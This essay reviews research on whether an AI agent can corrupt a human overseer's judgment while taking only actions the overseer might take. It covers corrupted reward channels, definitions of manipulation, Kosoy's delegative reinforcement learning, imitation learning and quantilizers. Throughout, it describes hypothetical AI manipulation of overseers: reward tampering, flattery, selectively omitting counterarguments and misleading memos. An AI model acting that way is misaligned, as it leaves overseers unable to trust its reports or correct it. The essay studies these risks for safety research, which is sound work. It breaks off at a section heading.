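# Can an AI shape its overseer's judgment using only actions the overseer would also take?

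## What an overseer's judgment is and what counts as shaping it

An overseer is the person or group whose approval, advice or corrections guide an AI system. The system is usually called an agent, meaning something that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Its actions are the things it can do at a given moment. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For example, a delivery robot's policy might give "turn left" a probability of 0.9 at a certain corner and "wait" a probability of 0.1.

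Developers rarely write a policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, the agent receives numerical rewards, and training searches for the policy that collects the most reward in total (Everitt and Hutter, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*). In chess, the reward can simply be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. Nobody has a formula for how helpful an answer is or how sound a research plan is, so a person's judgment has to stand in for one. Makers of chatbots collect human ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers with high predicted ratings. Other overseers give instructions, veto plans or decide when to switch the system off. In all these cases, what the AI does next depends on a person's judgment and on the beliefs and preferences behind it.

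An agent can raise its score by doing better work or by changing the overseer's verdict. An agent testing a new alloy for a laboratory might glue a picture in front of the camera so that a cracked sample looks whole, or offer the overseer money for a good rating. Another agent in the same job might run the tests properly, find that the alloy is very strong and that it corrodes in salt water, and report both findings truthfully, choosing only which to put first. An honest overseer would never fake the camera image, but would also have to put one finding first when writing that report. Some proposals for safe AI rely on this difference. They restrict the agent to actions its overseer might take, and assume that only actions outside that set can spoil the overseer's judgment.

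### What corruption means

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the idea of a spoiled verdict into mathematics. Every state of the world $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$, which is what the designers care about, and an observed reward $\hat R(s)$, which is what reaches the agent. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

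In a healthy state, $C_s(r) = r$, so the agent observes the true reward. Their example of an unhealthy state involves a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, $C_s(r) = 1$ for every $r$, so the robot observes full reward whatever it has done. The same formalism covers human supervisors, because observed reward can also differ from true reward when the agent has deceived or improperly influenced its supervisor. Corruption of an overseer is therefore a change after which the overseer's judgments no longer track what they were meant to judge.

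You cannot tell from approvals alone whether this has happened. Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret (how far it falls short of an agent that knew the environment) is at least half that of the worst policy. A robot that suspects the reward it gets from showers has equal grounds to suspect the reward it gets for baking cakes, so it needs information from outside the reward channel to tell a corrupt reward from a true one.

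*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a simple example of corruption. A human operator is equally likely to want any of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the agent must choose one. If the agent leaves the operator alone, the operator asks for the option they want. But the agent can manipulate the operator before they ask. This leaves their preference unchanged but raises the number they ask for by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0, so an operator who wants option 1 asks for option 2.

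An agent that knows about the shift can undo it by subtracting one from whatever it hears. This is a problem for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries to work out what the human wants and maximise that. If such an agent thinks the shift is probably real, its best policy is to manipulate the operator and then decode the request, with an expected utility for the human above 2/3. But if the operator was immune all along and asked for the right thing, the decoding picks a wrong option every time, and the expected utility is -2/3, worse than the zero from shutting down. An agent that leaves the operator alone and does as asked gets 2/3 in both cases.

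The example also shows what "track" has to mean. A listener who knows that a request has been shifted by one can still recover the full preference from it, but the request no longer means what it appears to mean. Since people normally take an overseer's instructions at face value, a judgment should count as sound only if it is right without being decoded.

### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

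Influence is the broadest of the related terms. It covers any change that an agent's behaviour makes to what a person believes, wants or does, including unintended changes. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion as influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and divides it by method. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and succeeds only if these survive the target's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or degrades the target's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception, which is deliberately causing a false belief, is a kind of manipulation. Coercion is not a kind of persuasion, because it removes options by force. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) instead lists manipulation, rational persuasion and coercion as separate ways of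 influencing behaviour, and many people use "persuasion" only for legitimate methods. The broad sense of persuasion suits overseers better, since an agent may persuade an overseer openly or without the overseer noticing.

People disagree about exactly where manipulation begins, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts the existing definitions by four ingredients (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and finds problems with all of them.

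A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would raise its reward in training. But systems do not always act on their incentives, and a network with random settings could in principle manipulate someone without having an incentive to. Requiring intent, which Carroll and colleagues understand as planning for how a behaviour serves an objective, would rule out such accidents, but nobody agrees on how to detect intent inside a neural network. Without that requirement, a system that makes a single covert and harmful move while exploring at random counts as a manipulator.

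Carroll and colleagues are more confident that manipulation is covert. They argue that a person who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they do not, so manipulation must be hidden. Philosophers have offered counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are hard to miss, yet most people call them manipulative. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk borrows the example of a man competing for a promotion who drinks in front of his rival, a recovering alcoholic, and keeps offering her alcohol without hiding his aim. Klenk proposes that a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and does not care whether the chosen method reveals to that person any reasons for it. He first called this carelessness, but renamed it indifference in *Rethinking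 Manipulation* because "careless" made readers think of lazy people, and manipulators are often painstaking.

Harm is awkward for a different reason. Someone has to say what the person would have been like otherwise, and people change without any help from AI, often for the better. One could compare them with how they would have developed without the system, but for a news recommender that could mean a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all, and the choice among these is partly political.

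The question about overseers can be answered without philosophers agreeing on what manipulation is. Most accounts define manipulation by its method, whereas corruption is defined by its result, and the evidence so far suggests that the method is a poor guide to the result. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India, in which a Gemini model argued for one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. How often the model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict how often it changed beliefs or behaviour. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, measured belief shifts in 1,035 people who had asked a chatbot for everyday advice. For some of these people, the chatbot was pursuing a hidden aim. When four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion were applied to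 the conversations, their scores did not correlate with the size of the shifts.

Both experiments measured how far beliefs moved, not whether they became less accurate, so they do not measure corruption directly. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, even the comparison group read information cards that favoured one option, so the results show what a conversation adds to a one-sided selection of material, not what the selection does by itself. Still, if manipulative tactics are a poor predictor of whether people change their minds at all, an overseer's developers could hardly confirm that the overseer's judgment is intact by checking the agent's transcripts for those tactics.

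### When a shaped judgment is still a sound one

Shaping someone's judgment can improve it, as good teaching does. Carroll and colleagues mention reinforcement learning systems that decide the order in which students meet mathematics exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change what students believe and does so systematically, and the students probably don't know why one exercise followed another. Some researchers would class all intentional influence as manipulative, including this. But the system has to influence students to be useful, and it improves their judgment rather than corrupting it, since they end up getting more answers right, even on problems it never showed them. An AI that taught its overseer to spot errors in computer code would shape the overseer's judgment in the same way. Carey and Everitt recommend something similar when they suggest that AI advisers could debate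 the merits of a plan to help the human give the right instruction.

An honest summary that changes its reader's mind is harder to judge, because there may be no known right answer to compare the reader's new view with. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the results of deliberative polls for comparison instead. In a deliberative poll, organisers give a random sample of citizens balanced briefing material, let them discuss it in small groups and question competing experts, and record their opinions before and after. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots, most of them about policy proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. The researchers did not tell the chatbots to persuade anyone, but about 44% of the people who discussed policy said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual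 participants' answers moved up or down by an average of 0.94 points on questions of US politics and 1.30 points on questions about AI chatbots. Across the 65 proposals, the net shifts tended to go in the same direction as the shifts after deliberation. A control group that chatted about travel showed no such pattern.

This is decent evidence that a chatbot can change people's minds without corrupting their judgment. It is weaker evidence about any particular summary, because the association is an average over many people and proposals, and the match with deliberation was incomplete. Deliberation had brought participants' opinions closer together, while after the chatbot conversations their opinions were slightly further apart, though not clearly more so than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues warn that chatbots may change minds in quite different ways than deliberation does, and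 they advise against using their benchmark as a training target.

Steering can be manipulative even when every sentence is honest. A doctor who tells a patient both the survival rate and the death rate for an operation must give one of them first, and defenders of such gentle steering say it can't be manipulative if it is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes. The agent with the two alloy findings must also choose which to present first, and it could choose the order to help the overseer understand them or to raise its own score.

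Suppose a flattering adviser tells the overseer that her plan is excellent, and it is. She believes him, and her belief is true. But he would have said the same about a terrible plan, as may an AI that has learned in training that praise earns approval. If nine in ten of her plans are good and she relies on him, she will be right nine times out of ten, but every bad plan will get through. In the notation above, her judgment has become $C_s(r) = 1$, the same function as the shower's. The function is still corrupt when the true value is also 1, though the error is then invisible. The adviser also fails Klenk's test, because he did not care whether his praise showed her any reason to think well of the plan.

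So accuracy looks like the best standard, if it covers the range of cases an overseer might face and not just the case at hand. Carey and Everitt use a version of it. They call a human vigilant if the human asks for shutdown whenever the expected outcome of letting the agent continue is worse than that of stopping it, given the information available. A vigilant human may also ask for shutdown more often than that. They admit that vigilance protects only the shutdown decision. For example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant human would have no reason to switch it off.

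Accuracy stops working as a test when the overseer is judging their own preferences. If an agent slowly changes what its overseer likes, the overseer's later ratings may match the new likes perfectly, and there is no independent fact to check them against. Whether the influence is hidden is a weak substitute, since the maths tutor's influence is hidden and the man with the drinks is open about his. Hidden influence is mainly a reason to look more closely. Carroll and colleagues note that asking people whether anything influenced them is also unreliable, because they may not know and the question itself encourages them to say yes.

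A better fallback is to ask whether the overseer would endorse the change if she learned how it came about. The *International AI Safety Report* treats authentic endorsement of one's new beliefs as a mark of rational persuasion, and Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users how they want to be influenced and, after a change, whether they approve of it. This test separates the examples fairly well. A student who learned the reason for the order of the exercises would probably be grateful, whereas the overseer who learned that her adviser praises everything would stop listening to him. The test's weakness is that the agent has already changed the person whose endorsement is sought. Learning how the change happened can undo misplaced trust in a flatterer, but it may do little to change an acquired taste, and someone with new preferences may sincerely approve of having them.

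The question is therefore whether an agent can cause its overseer's judgment to stop tracking what it was meant to judge, while taking only actions the overseer would also take.

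## The support assumption: never doing what the overseer would never do

Vanessa Kosoy, then a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, described conditions under which the answer is no. Her agent can hand any decision to a human overseer, whom her papers call the advisor. When the agent acts for itself, it takes only ordinary actions, meaning those the overseer might have taken in the same situation because the overseer's policy gives them a probability above zero. These actions make up the support of that policy in that situation.

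The argument comes down to three premises:

- Premise 1: the agent takes only ordinary actions.
- Premise 2: ordinary actions never corrupt the overseer.
- Premise 3: the agent can tell which actions are ordinary.

Let $h$ be everything that has happened so far, $\pi(a \mid h)$ the probability that the agent takes action $a$ next, and $\upsilon(a \mid h)$ the probability that the overseer would. Premise 1 then reads

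$$\pi(a \mid h) > 0 \;\Rightarrow\; \upsilon(a \mid h) > 0,$$

and Premise 2 means that if the overseer is sound after $h$ and $\upsilon(a \mid h) > 0$, she is still sound after $a$. If she is sound at the start, she is therefore sound after one action, then after two, and so on for ever. Premise 3 plays no part in this deduction, but without it nobody could build an agent that satisfies Premise 1.

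Premise 2 restates the support assumption. If ordinary actions never corrupt the overseer, then only an action she would never take can corrupt her. Kosoy does not number her premises, but she stated this one explicitly in a 2019 discussion under the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, where she wrote that her method stops an agent from hacking its own reward, "assuming that, in uncorrupt states, the advisor's actions don't lead to corruption". The premise has to hold in every uncorrupted situation the agent can bring about, including many that the overseer would never reach by herself.

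### An overseer who rarely makes costly mistakes

Kosoy described her first setting in 2017, in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The overseer knows how the environment works and what the reward is, but the agent knows neither. At any point the agent can delegate by letting the overseer choose the next action and watching what the overseer does. The agent learns from these choices what the overseer wants and what is safe.

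The overseer need not be perfect, but the more an action costs, the less likely she is to take it. *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, from November 2017, gives the rule as

$$\upsilon(a \mid h) = e^{-\beta L(h,a)} \cdot \max_{a^*} \upsilon(a^* \mid h).$$

Here $L$ is the loss the overseer attaches to an action, which is zero for her favourite, and $\beta$ measures how sharply she avoids losses. Over time, her $L$ must add up to at least the value actually lost. Suppose $\beta$ is 50 and the most an agent can earn in its whole life is 1. An action with a loss of 0.1 is then $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%, as likely as her favourite, and one with a loss of 0.5 is about a hundred-billionth as likely. No finite loss makes the probability exactly zero.

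Corruption here includes sabotaging the channel between overseer and AI, replacing the overseer, and manipulating the overseer. Kosoy's original version required the overseer to behave as if the agent would do its worst forever once corruption had occurred, a requirement she thought much too strong. In the November version, the overseer may do anything once corrupted, as long as every route to corruption includes an action with $L = \infty$. Since $e^{-\infty}$ is 0, this is "an action that the advisor would never take".

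Setting $L = \infty$ means that the overseer's probability is zero. It does not measure how bad corruption is, because total utility lies between 0 and 1 and so nothing in the model can be infinitely bad. Kosoy therefore makes the support assumption to find out what would follow from it, without deriving it from the badness of corruption or anything else about people.

The November version also covers partial corruption, in which the overseer still gives useful advice but may understate each loss by some amount $\delta$. Her extra reluctance to enter the corrupt state must then outweigh the total of her later errors, roughly $\delta$ times the number of rounds the agent plans ahead. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 1,000 rounds, the total is 10, which is ten times the most the agent could ever earn. If a single step leads into the corrupt state and $\beta$ is 100, the overseer can be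 at most $e^{-1000}$ times as likely to take that step as to take her favourite action, which is only slightly weaker than requiring that she never take it.

Given such an overseer, Kosoy proves that the agent gets nearly all the available value as its horizon $t$ grows, provided that $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$. A reader of the 2017 post worked out where the exponent comes from. The agent acts alone when some action has an expected loss below $1/(\beta t^{1/3})$, so over about $t$ rounds its own mistakes add up to a loss of up to $t^{2/3}/\beta$. It delegates in about $t^{2/3}$ rounds and loses about $1/\beta$ each time because the overseer is imperfect, which gives the same total. Both losses vanish only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, so the overseer has to become steadily more careful as the agent plans further ahead. The post calls its assumption about her "unrealistically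 strong".

### Traps and the sane overseer

Kosoy tends to solve a problem under generous assumptions and then remove them one by one, as she explained in a comment on *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (October 2017) then dropped the requirement that the overseer prefer the best action, and *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gave a fuller treatment. The agent can see the rewards, and the environment has finitely many states and actions.

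The main danger is now a trap, a state that permanently lowers what the agent can achieve. Most learning algorithms with performance guarantees work by trying everything, which is fatal if there are traps. Kosoy's agent has an extra action, written $\bot$, which means "delegate". She calls an overseer $\epsilon$-sane if two conditions hold in every state $s$:

- every action in the support of $\upsilon(\cdot \mid s)$ is safe, in that it gives up no long-run value;
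- some action that is optimal in the long run has $\upsilon(a \mid s) > \epsilon$.

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses. Each is a joint guess about how the environment works and how the overseer behaves, and in each the overseer is sane.

1. At the start of every interval of $T$ rounds, the agent draws one hypothesis at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each.
2. In each round, it finds the best action according to that hypothesis.
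3. It goes through every hypothesis it still holds and checks whether the overseer in that hypothesis might take this action. If all of them give the action a positive probability, the agent takes it. If even one gives it zero, the agent delegates.
4. It observes the new state, and the overseer's action if it delegated, and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.
5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If the hypothesis it drew in step 1 has gone, then for the rest of the interval it takes any action that passes the check in step 3, or delegates if none does.

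The check in step 3 uses the agent's guesses about the overseer, without involving the overseer herself. This makes the agent cautious. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) contrasts two principles, "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do" and "Don't do anything I might never do", and Kosoy's agent follows the second.

This is safe because, as long as the true hypothesis is still on the list, the agent takes only actions the real overseer might take, and a sane overseer takes only safe actions. With $N$ hypotheses and a threshold of $\eta$, the chance that the agent ever discards the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, or 0.9% with ten hypotheses and a threshold of one in a thousand. The agent also stops delegating eventually. It delegates only when its hypotheses disagree about what the overseer might do, so it learns something each time it watches her, and it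 starts with only a limited amount to learn.

Kosoy's main theorem bounds the agent's regret, its shortfall from the best possible policy. The bound, as a share of everything attainable, shrinks with the fourth root of the horizon, so an agent that plans 10,000 times further ahead has a bound one tenth the size. The number of delegations grows only with the fourth root of the horizon. But the bound gets much worse with more hypotheses. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, ten hypotheses require a horizon of well over a million rounds before the bound rules out any level of regret. The agent might do far better than its bound, but the theorem is best read as a proof that this kind of learning is possible.

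Kosoy handles corruption with a small change: in each hypothesis, she replaces every corrupt state with a state that has zero reward and no way out, then runs the same algorithm. This makes corruption another kind of trap, and Premise 2 becomes part of the requirement that the overseer be sane. The agent avoids corrupt states however much reward it would observe there. MIRI's *New paper* (2019) explains that Kosoy left this result out of the published version to save space.

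The October post calls its requirements "still unrealistic for humans in the real world", since an overseer who meets them can avoid every catastrophe without help. Corruption in people is also a matter of degree. In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy agreed that if real overseers avoid most but not all corruption, her model is "extremely simplified".

### Two actions, one of them a trap

Kosoy's paper opens with a small example. An agent in state $s_1$ can take action $a$, which keeps it there and gives a reward of 1 each round, or action $b$, which moves it to $s_2$, where it gets 0 forever. In a second possible world, the effects of $a$ and $b$ are swapped.

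An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess its first move. If it plays $a$ with probability $p$, it loses almost everything with probability $1-p$ in the first world and with probability $p$ in the second. One of these probabilities is at least a half, and nothing the agent does later can help.

Now suppose the agent has a sane overseer. In the first world she must always take $a$, since $b$ is unsafe, and in the second she must always take $b$. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/2 to each hypothesis. Suppose it draws the first, which recommends $a$. Under the second hypothesis, the overseer takes $a$ with probability zero, so the agent delegates. The overseer takes $a$, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent takes $a$ from then on, having delegated once and lost nothing.

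The same calculation applies to the alloy tester that could glue a picture in front of the laboratory's camera. Let $a$ be running the test honestly and $b$ be using the picture. Using the picture would yield more observed reward, since every sample would look perfect. But the agent treats any state in which the overseer is fooled as worthless, and seeing her do the job once is enough for it to learn which action leads to such a state.

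The method is less reassuring if the overseer sometimes slips. Suppose $b$ is now reading out the machine's verdict before the overseer has looked at the sample, and each time this happens there is a one in a hundred chance that she stops looking at samples for good. When she does the job herself, she reads the verdict first about once in a thousand rounds. All the agent's hypotheses assume that she is sane, so any hypothesis in which $b$ can corrupt her assigns zero probability to her taking it. If she takes $b$ in a delegated round and is unharmed, the agent drops all those hypotheses. If $b$ also saves a little time, the agent will take it in every round from then on. With the agent, she keeps looking at samples for about 100 rounds on average, compared with 100,000 if she worked alone.

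Premise 2 fails here, because $b$ was ordinary and could corrupt her. The strict version rules out only actions the overseer would never take, so an action the overseer takes in one case in a thousand is in the support, and the agent may then take it any number of times. Kosoy's later, softened version instead limits how far the agent's policy may diverge from the overseer's.

### The case for the restriction

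The restriction still has considerable advantages. Kosoy's agent doesn't need an agreed definition of manipulation or a list of manipulative tactics. The overseer may be unable to say exactly what is wrong with gluing a picture in front of a camera, but she won't do it, and the agent can learn from that. Delegation also gives the agent information from outside the reward channel, which Everitt and colleagues showed to be necessary.

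Such an agent can also be much better at the job than its overseer, as long as she occasionally takes the best action at each step. If a task has ten steps and she gets each one right one time in twenty, she will do the whole task perfectly about once in ten trillion attempts. The agent can learn to do it perfectly every time. It can learn harmful sequences too. If ten ordinary remarks in the right order would mislead her, the agent can learn to make them in that order every time.

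An AI probably needs some way to ask for help in any case. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that when mistakes are irreparable, any algorithm in general either queries a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. They also show that the need for help fades if the mentor's policy comes from a class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless.

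Another way to stay inside the support is to copy the human. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), an imitator keeps a set of plausible models of a human demonstrator. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. If one model assigns an action a probability of 0.11 and another assigns it 0.44, the imitator takes it with probability 0.11. These lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

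Cohen and colleagues tested this on a simulated travel agency whose clients quit if its restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. They also proved that if the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause an event, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too.

That theorem comes close to what an overseer would want, but its bound is loose. With the travel agency's settings, and if the half-million models start out equally plausible, the bound excludes something only if the demonstrator's probability of causing it is less than one divided by a number with more than twenty quintillion digits. In practice, the theorem protects against what the demonstrator would never do but gives little protection against what she would do once in a million times.

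*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) makes a simpler argument about the largest risks. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few humans would accept human extinction if they had such control. An AI that took control and then let humanity die out would therefore be very easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes an imitator towards being indistinguishable from a human, so Cohen and Hutter say that anyone who expects such an outcome should explain carefully how the training would go wrong.

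One objection is that lack of ability may be the only reason people haven't taken over the world. Nobody knows what an ordinary person would do with that power, so knowing that an AI imitates people faithfully doesn't tell us what it would do with it. History shows which outcomes humans have produced at human levels of ability. That evidence covers an imitator that stays at those levels, but it might not cover a far more capable one.

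The argument has a bigger problem with the corruption of an overseer, because such behavior has plenty of precedent. People flatter their bosses, hide bad news and talk each other into things every day. A faithful imitator of humans would do these things too, about as often as humans do, but an agent that merely stays inside the support could do them whenever they served its goals. Cohen and Hutter's argument is strongest against acts without precedent, such as taking over the world or rewiring an overseer's brain.

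### The diary

In his 2019 newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah explained why Kosoy needs both conditions on the overseer. If the overseer could fall into traps, so could an agent that learned from her, and if she never acted optimally, the agent could not learn the best policy from her. Shah thought both conditions were unrealistic for a human, though he understood that Kosoy meant to weaken them. He also doubted that traps were the right thing to worry about, because he thought an AI was unlikely to cause an irreversible catastrophe by accident and much more likely to cause one on purpose.

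Kosoy replied that many deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as the result of ignorance. An agent that hacks its own reward acts intentionally, but it also lacks an accurate model of which states are corrupt. If it had that model, or knew that it lacked one, it would avoid those states or delegate.

Shah then gave a harder case, in which an AI that wants to make paperclips has built a complicated gadget. The overseer does not realise that the gadget is a self-replicating nanorobot that will turn everything into paperclips. Shah did not find it obvious that delegation would help, or that it offered any safety beyond having a human review all of the AI's actions.

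Kosoy answered that the overseer would not do something weird and complicated that she did not understand, so the AI could not either. To keep this from ruling out every ambitious plan, Kosoy proposed that the overseer keep a diary, which counts as part of the environment, and write down her reasoning in it before acting on a complicated plan. The AI then has to write an explanation that the overseer can understand and finds convincing before it carries out such a plan. Kosoy agreed that the existing version was more or less a way to get human review with fewer reviews, though she had a very conservative reviewer in mind.

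The diary also helps with a more ordinary problem. An overseer who acts sensibly on her own may be lost if she has to take over from an AI halfway through building a nuclear reactor. This could happen even if the AI had acted exactly as she would have, because its reasoning would be hidden from her. A diary would at least give her notes to work from.

The support assumption also gives some protection against manipulation. The AI's explanation has to be one the overseer could have produced, which rules out a string of symbols that hypnotises her, or an argument that relies on a weakness in human reasoning that no human has ever noticed. The AI also can't cite fabricated evidence if she would never do so.

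Kosoy said that this was not enough. The AI could write down every argument for its position that the overseer might have thought of and leave out every argument against it. Every line in the diary would be ordinary, but the overseer could still end up badly wrong. This is a counterexample to Premise 2, which Kosoy has done the most to make precise. She hoped to fix the problem with ideas from debate, where a second AI would presumably have a reason to supply the arguments the first left out.

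Another tension in the proposal is that diary entries are easiest to treat as harmless if one assumes that writing has no side effects on the world, yet the AI writes them to convince the overseer, who is part of the world. The more convincing the entries are, the more the AI shapes her judgment through them.

### How finely to describe an action

The support assumption requires a list of possible actions. In Kosoy's model, as in chess, that list is given. An AI that writes for its overseer has no such list, so whether its next action is in the support depends on how someone describes the action.

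Any overseer who works in an office might write a memo, so "write a memo" is in her support. But she is extremely unlikely to write any particular 500-word memo. Suppose, very conservatively, that she has just two equally likely ways to continue after each word. The probability that she writes one particular text is then $2^{-500}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Nobody will ever see her write it, and we could not distinguish that probability from zero with any realistic model of her.

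With the coarse description, Premise 1 is easy to satisfy and restricts almost nothing. Since writing a memo is ordinary, the agent may write any memo, including the most misleading one it can find. Premise 2 clearly doesn't hold for every possible memo, as it would then need to.

The fine description makes Premise 2 more believable, because an honest overseer might well never write the particular texts that would deceive her. But the agent can no longer do anything useful. Kosoy's second condition requires the overseer to take an optimal action with probability above $\epsilon$, and here $\epsilon$ would have to be smaller than $10^{-150}$. Kosoy's bound on the number of delegations grows at least in proportion to $1/\epsilon$, so the agent could end up asking the overseer to write every memo herself.

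One could instead apply the assumption word by word, which is roughly how language models produce text. The overseer's probability for each next word is then large enough to estimate. If every word has a probability above zero given the words before it, so does the whole text, so the strict assumption is unchanged. But any practical rule needs a threshold above zero, and what a threshold permits depends on whether it applies to each word or to the whole text. Suppose an agent may use any word that the overseer would choose at least one time in a thousand. It could write 500 words that she would each choose one time in a hundred, and every word would pass easily, even though the probability of the whole text would be $10^{-1000}$.

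States raise the same difficulty as actions. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that the exact same state never appears twice in the real world, whereas an agent with Kosoy's finite list of states can eventually ask about every one. They measure how similar two states are and let the agent apply what it has learned about one to the other, with less confidence the further apart they are. This lets them prove that an agent can approach its mentor's performance while asking less and less often, even with infinitely many states. But their agent still chooses from a finite list of actions.

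A similar measure for memos would have to put misleading memos far from honest ones. Similarity of wording won't do that, since two memos can share nearly every sentence and differ only in whether they mention that the alloy corrodes in salt water. The measure would have to compare memos by their effect on the reader, which requires someone to know beforehand which ones would corrupt the overseer. Keeping to ordinary actions was attractive because nobody would need to know this.

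## Limiting how often instead of whether: quantilizers and divergence bounds

Limiting how often the agent does something avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose that the overseer unintentionally writes a misleading memo one time in a thousand, and that the agent may write any particular memo at most ten times as often as she would. The agent then writes a misleading memo at most one time in a hundred, and nobody has to know which memos are misleading to guarantee this. The guarantee also doesn't depend on whether someone describes the memos coarsely or word by word, because a limit on every single text also limits every group of texts by the same factor.

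The factor of ten is a density ratio, the agent's probability of taking an action divided by the overseer's. Capping this ratio allows a weaker version of Premise 2, in which ordinary actions may corrupt the overseer's judgment as long as the base rate of corruption, meaning how often she would corrupt it herself if she acted alone, is low. The weaker premise is much easier to believe than the strict one, because people skim reports and talk themselves into things without any help from an AI.

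The cap also helps the laboratory overseer who occasionally reads the machine's verdict before looking at the sample. The strict rule let the agent do this in every round, which cut her average number of sound rounds from 100,000 to about 100. If the agent may do it at most ten times as often as she does, her average is at least 10,000.

Kosoy's softened version, from her 2019 exchange with Shah, works similarly. The agent does what the overseer would do on her "best day", without dividing actions into legal and illegal ones.

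### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed an agent with such a cap built in, called a quantilizer. It needs a base policy, a trusted or human-like policy to stay close to. The agent ranks the base policy's possible actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely the base policy is to take each one. With $q = 1$ it copies the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks towards 0 it turns into an optimiser that always takes the best of the base policy's possible actions.

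Let $D(a)$ be the base policy's probability of taking action $a$, and $Q_q(a)$ the quantilizer's. In the definition given by Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, an action inside the top fraction gets probability $D(a)/q$ and an action outside it gets zero. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. It follows that

$$Q_q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}.$$

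Now let $c(a)$ be the chance that action $a$ corrupts the overseer. The base rate of corruption is $\varepsilon = \sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$, and the quantilizer's chance of corrupting her is

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{q}.$$

With a base rate of 0.001 and $q = 0.1$, the bound is 1%. For example, with 1,000 equally likely reports, one of which would corrupt the overseer, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 that score best. It picks the corrupting report 1% of the time if that report is among the 100, and never otherwise. The bound therefore describes the worst case, which is quite plausible when the score is the overseer's own approval, since a report that corrupts her judgment may well earn a high rating.

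With a base rate of 0.2, the bound is 2, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 reports would corrupt her, and they could fill all of the top 100 places. The bound is useful only when the base rate is well below $q$.

MIRI's summary of Taylor's work adds that no other strategy does better under the same guaranteed limit on harm. Suppose the designers know that the base policy rarely corrupts the overseer, but not which actions are responsible. If an agent takes some action 50 times as often as the base policy does, that action could be the only dangerous one, and the agent would then corrupt the overseer 50 times as often. A guarantee therefore requires a cap on this ratio for every action. Given a cap of $1/q$, an agent scores highest by raising the best actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. A commenter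 on *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, considers this result more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy.

The random choice is essential. An agent that always wrote the single best memo would write it perhaps $10^{150}$ times as often as the overseer would, even though she has some chance of writing it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if the agent instead picks at random from a large class of memos, the designers can trust the class without trusting any particular memo in it.

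Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which an agent could earn a high score without doing what the designers wanted. In a pinball game, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers so that it keeps bouncing. The quantilizers learned from recordings of human play. In all three tasks, agents that maximised the score exploited the loophole, and the quantilizers did better than these agents at the intended task. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task that met the conditions of the theorem. One likely reason is that the quantilizer has to learn the base policy from a limited number of recordings (380 games for pinball) and so only approximates the distribution in the theorem.

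### Finding out the base rate

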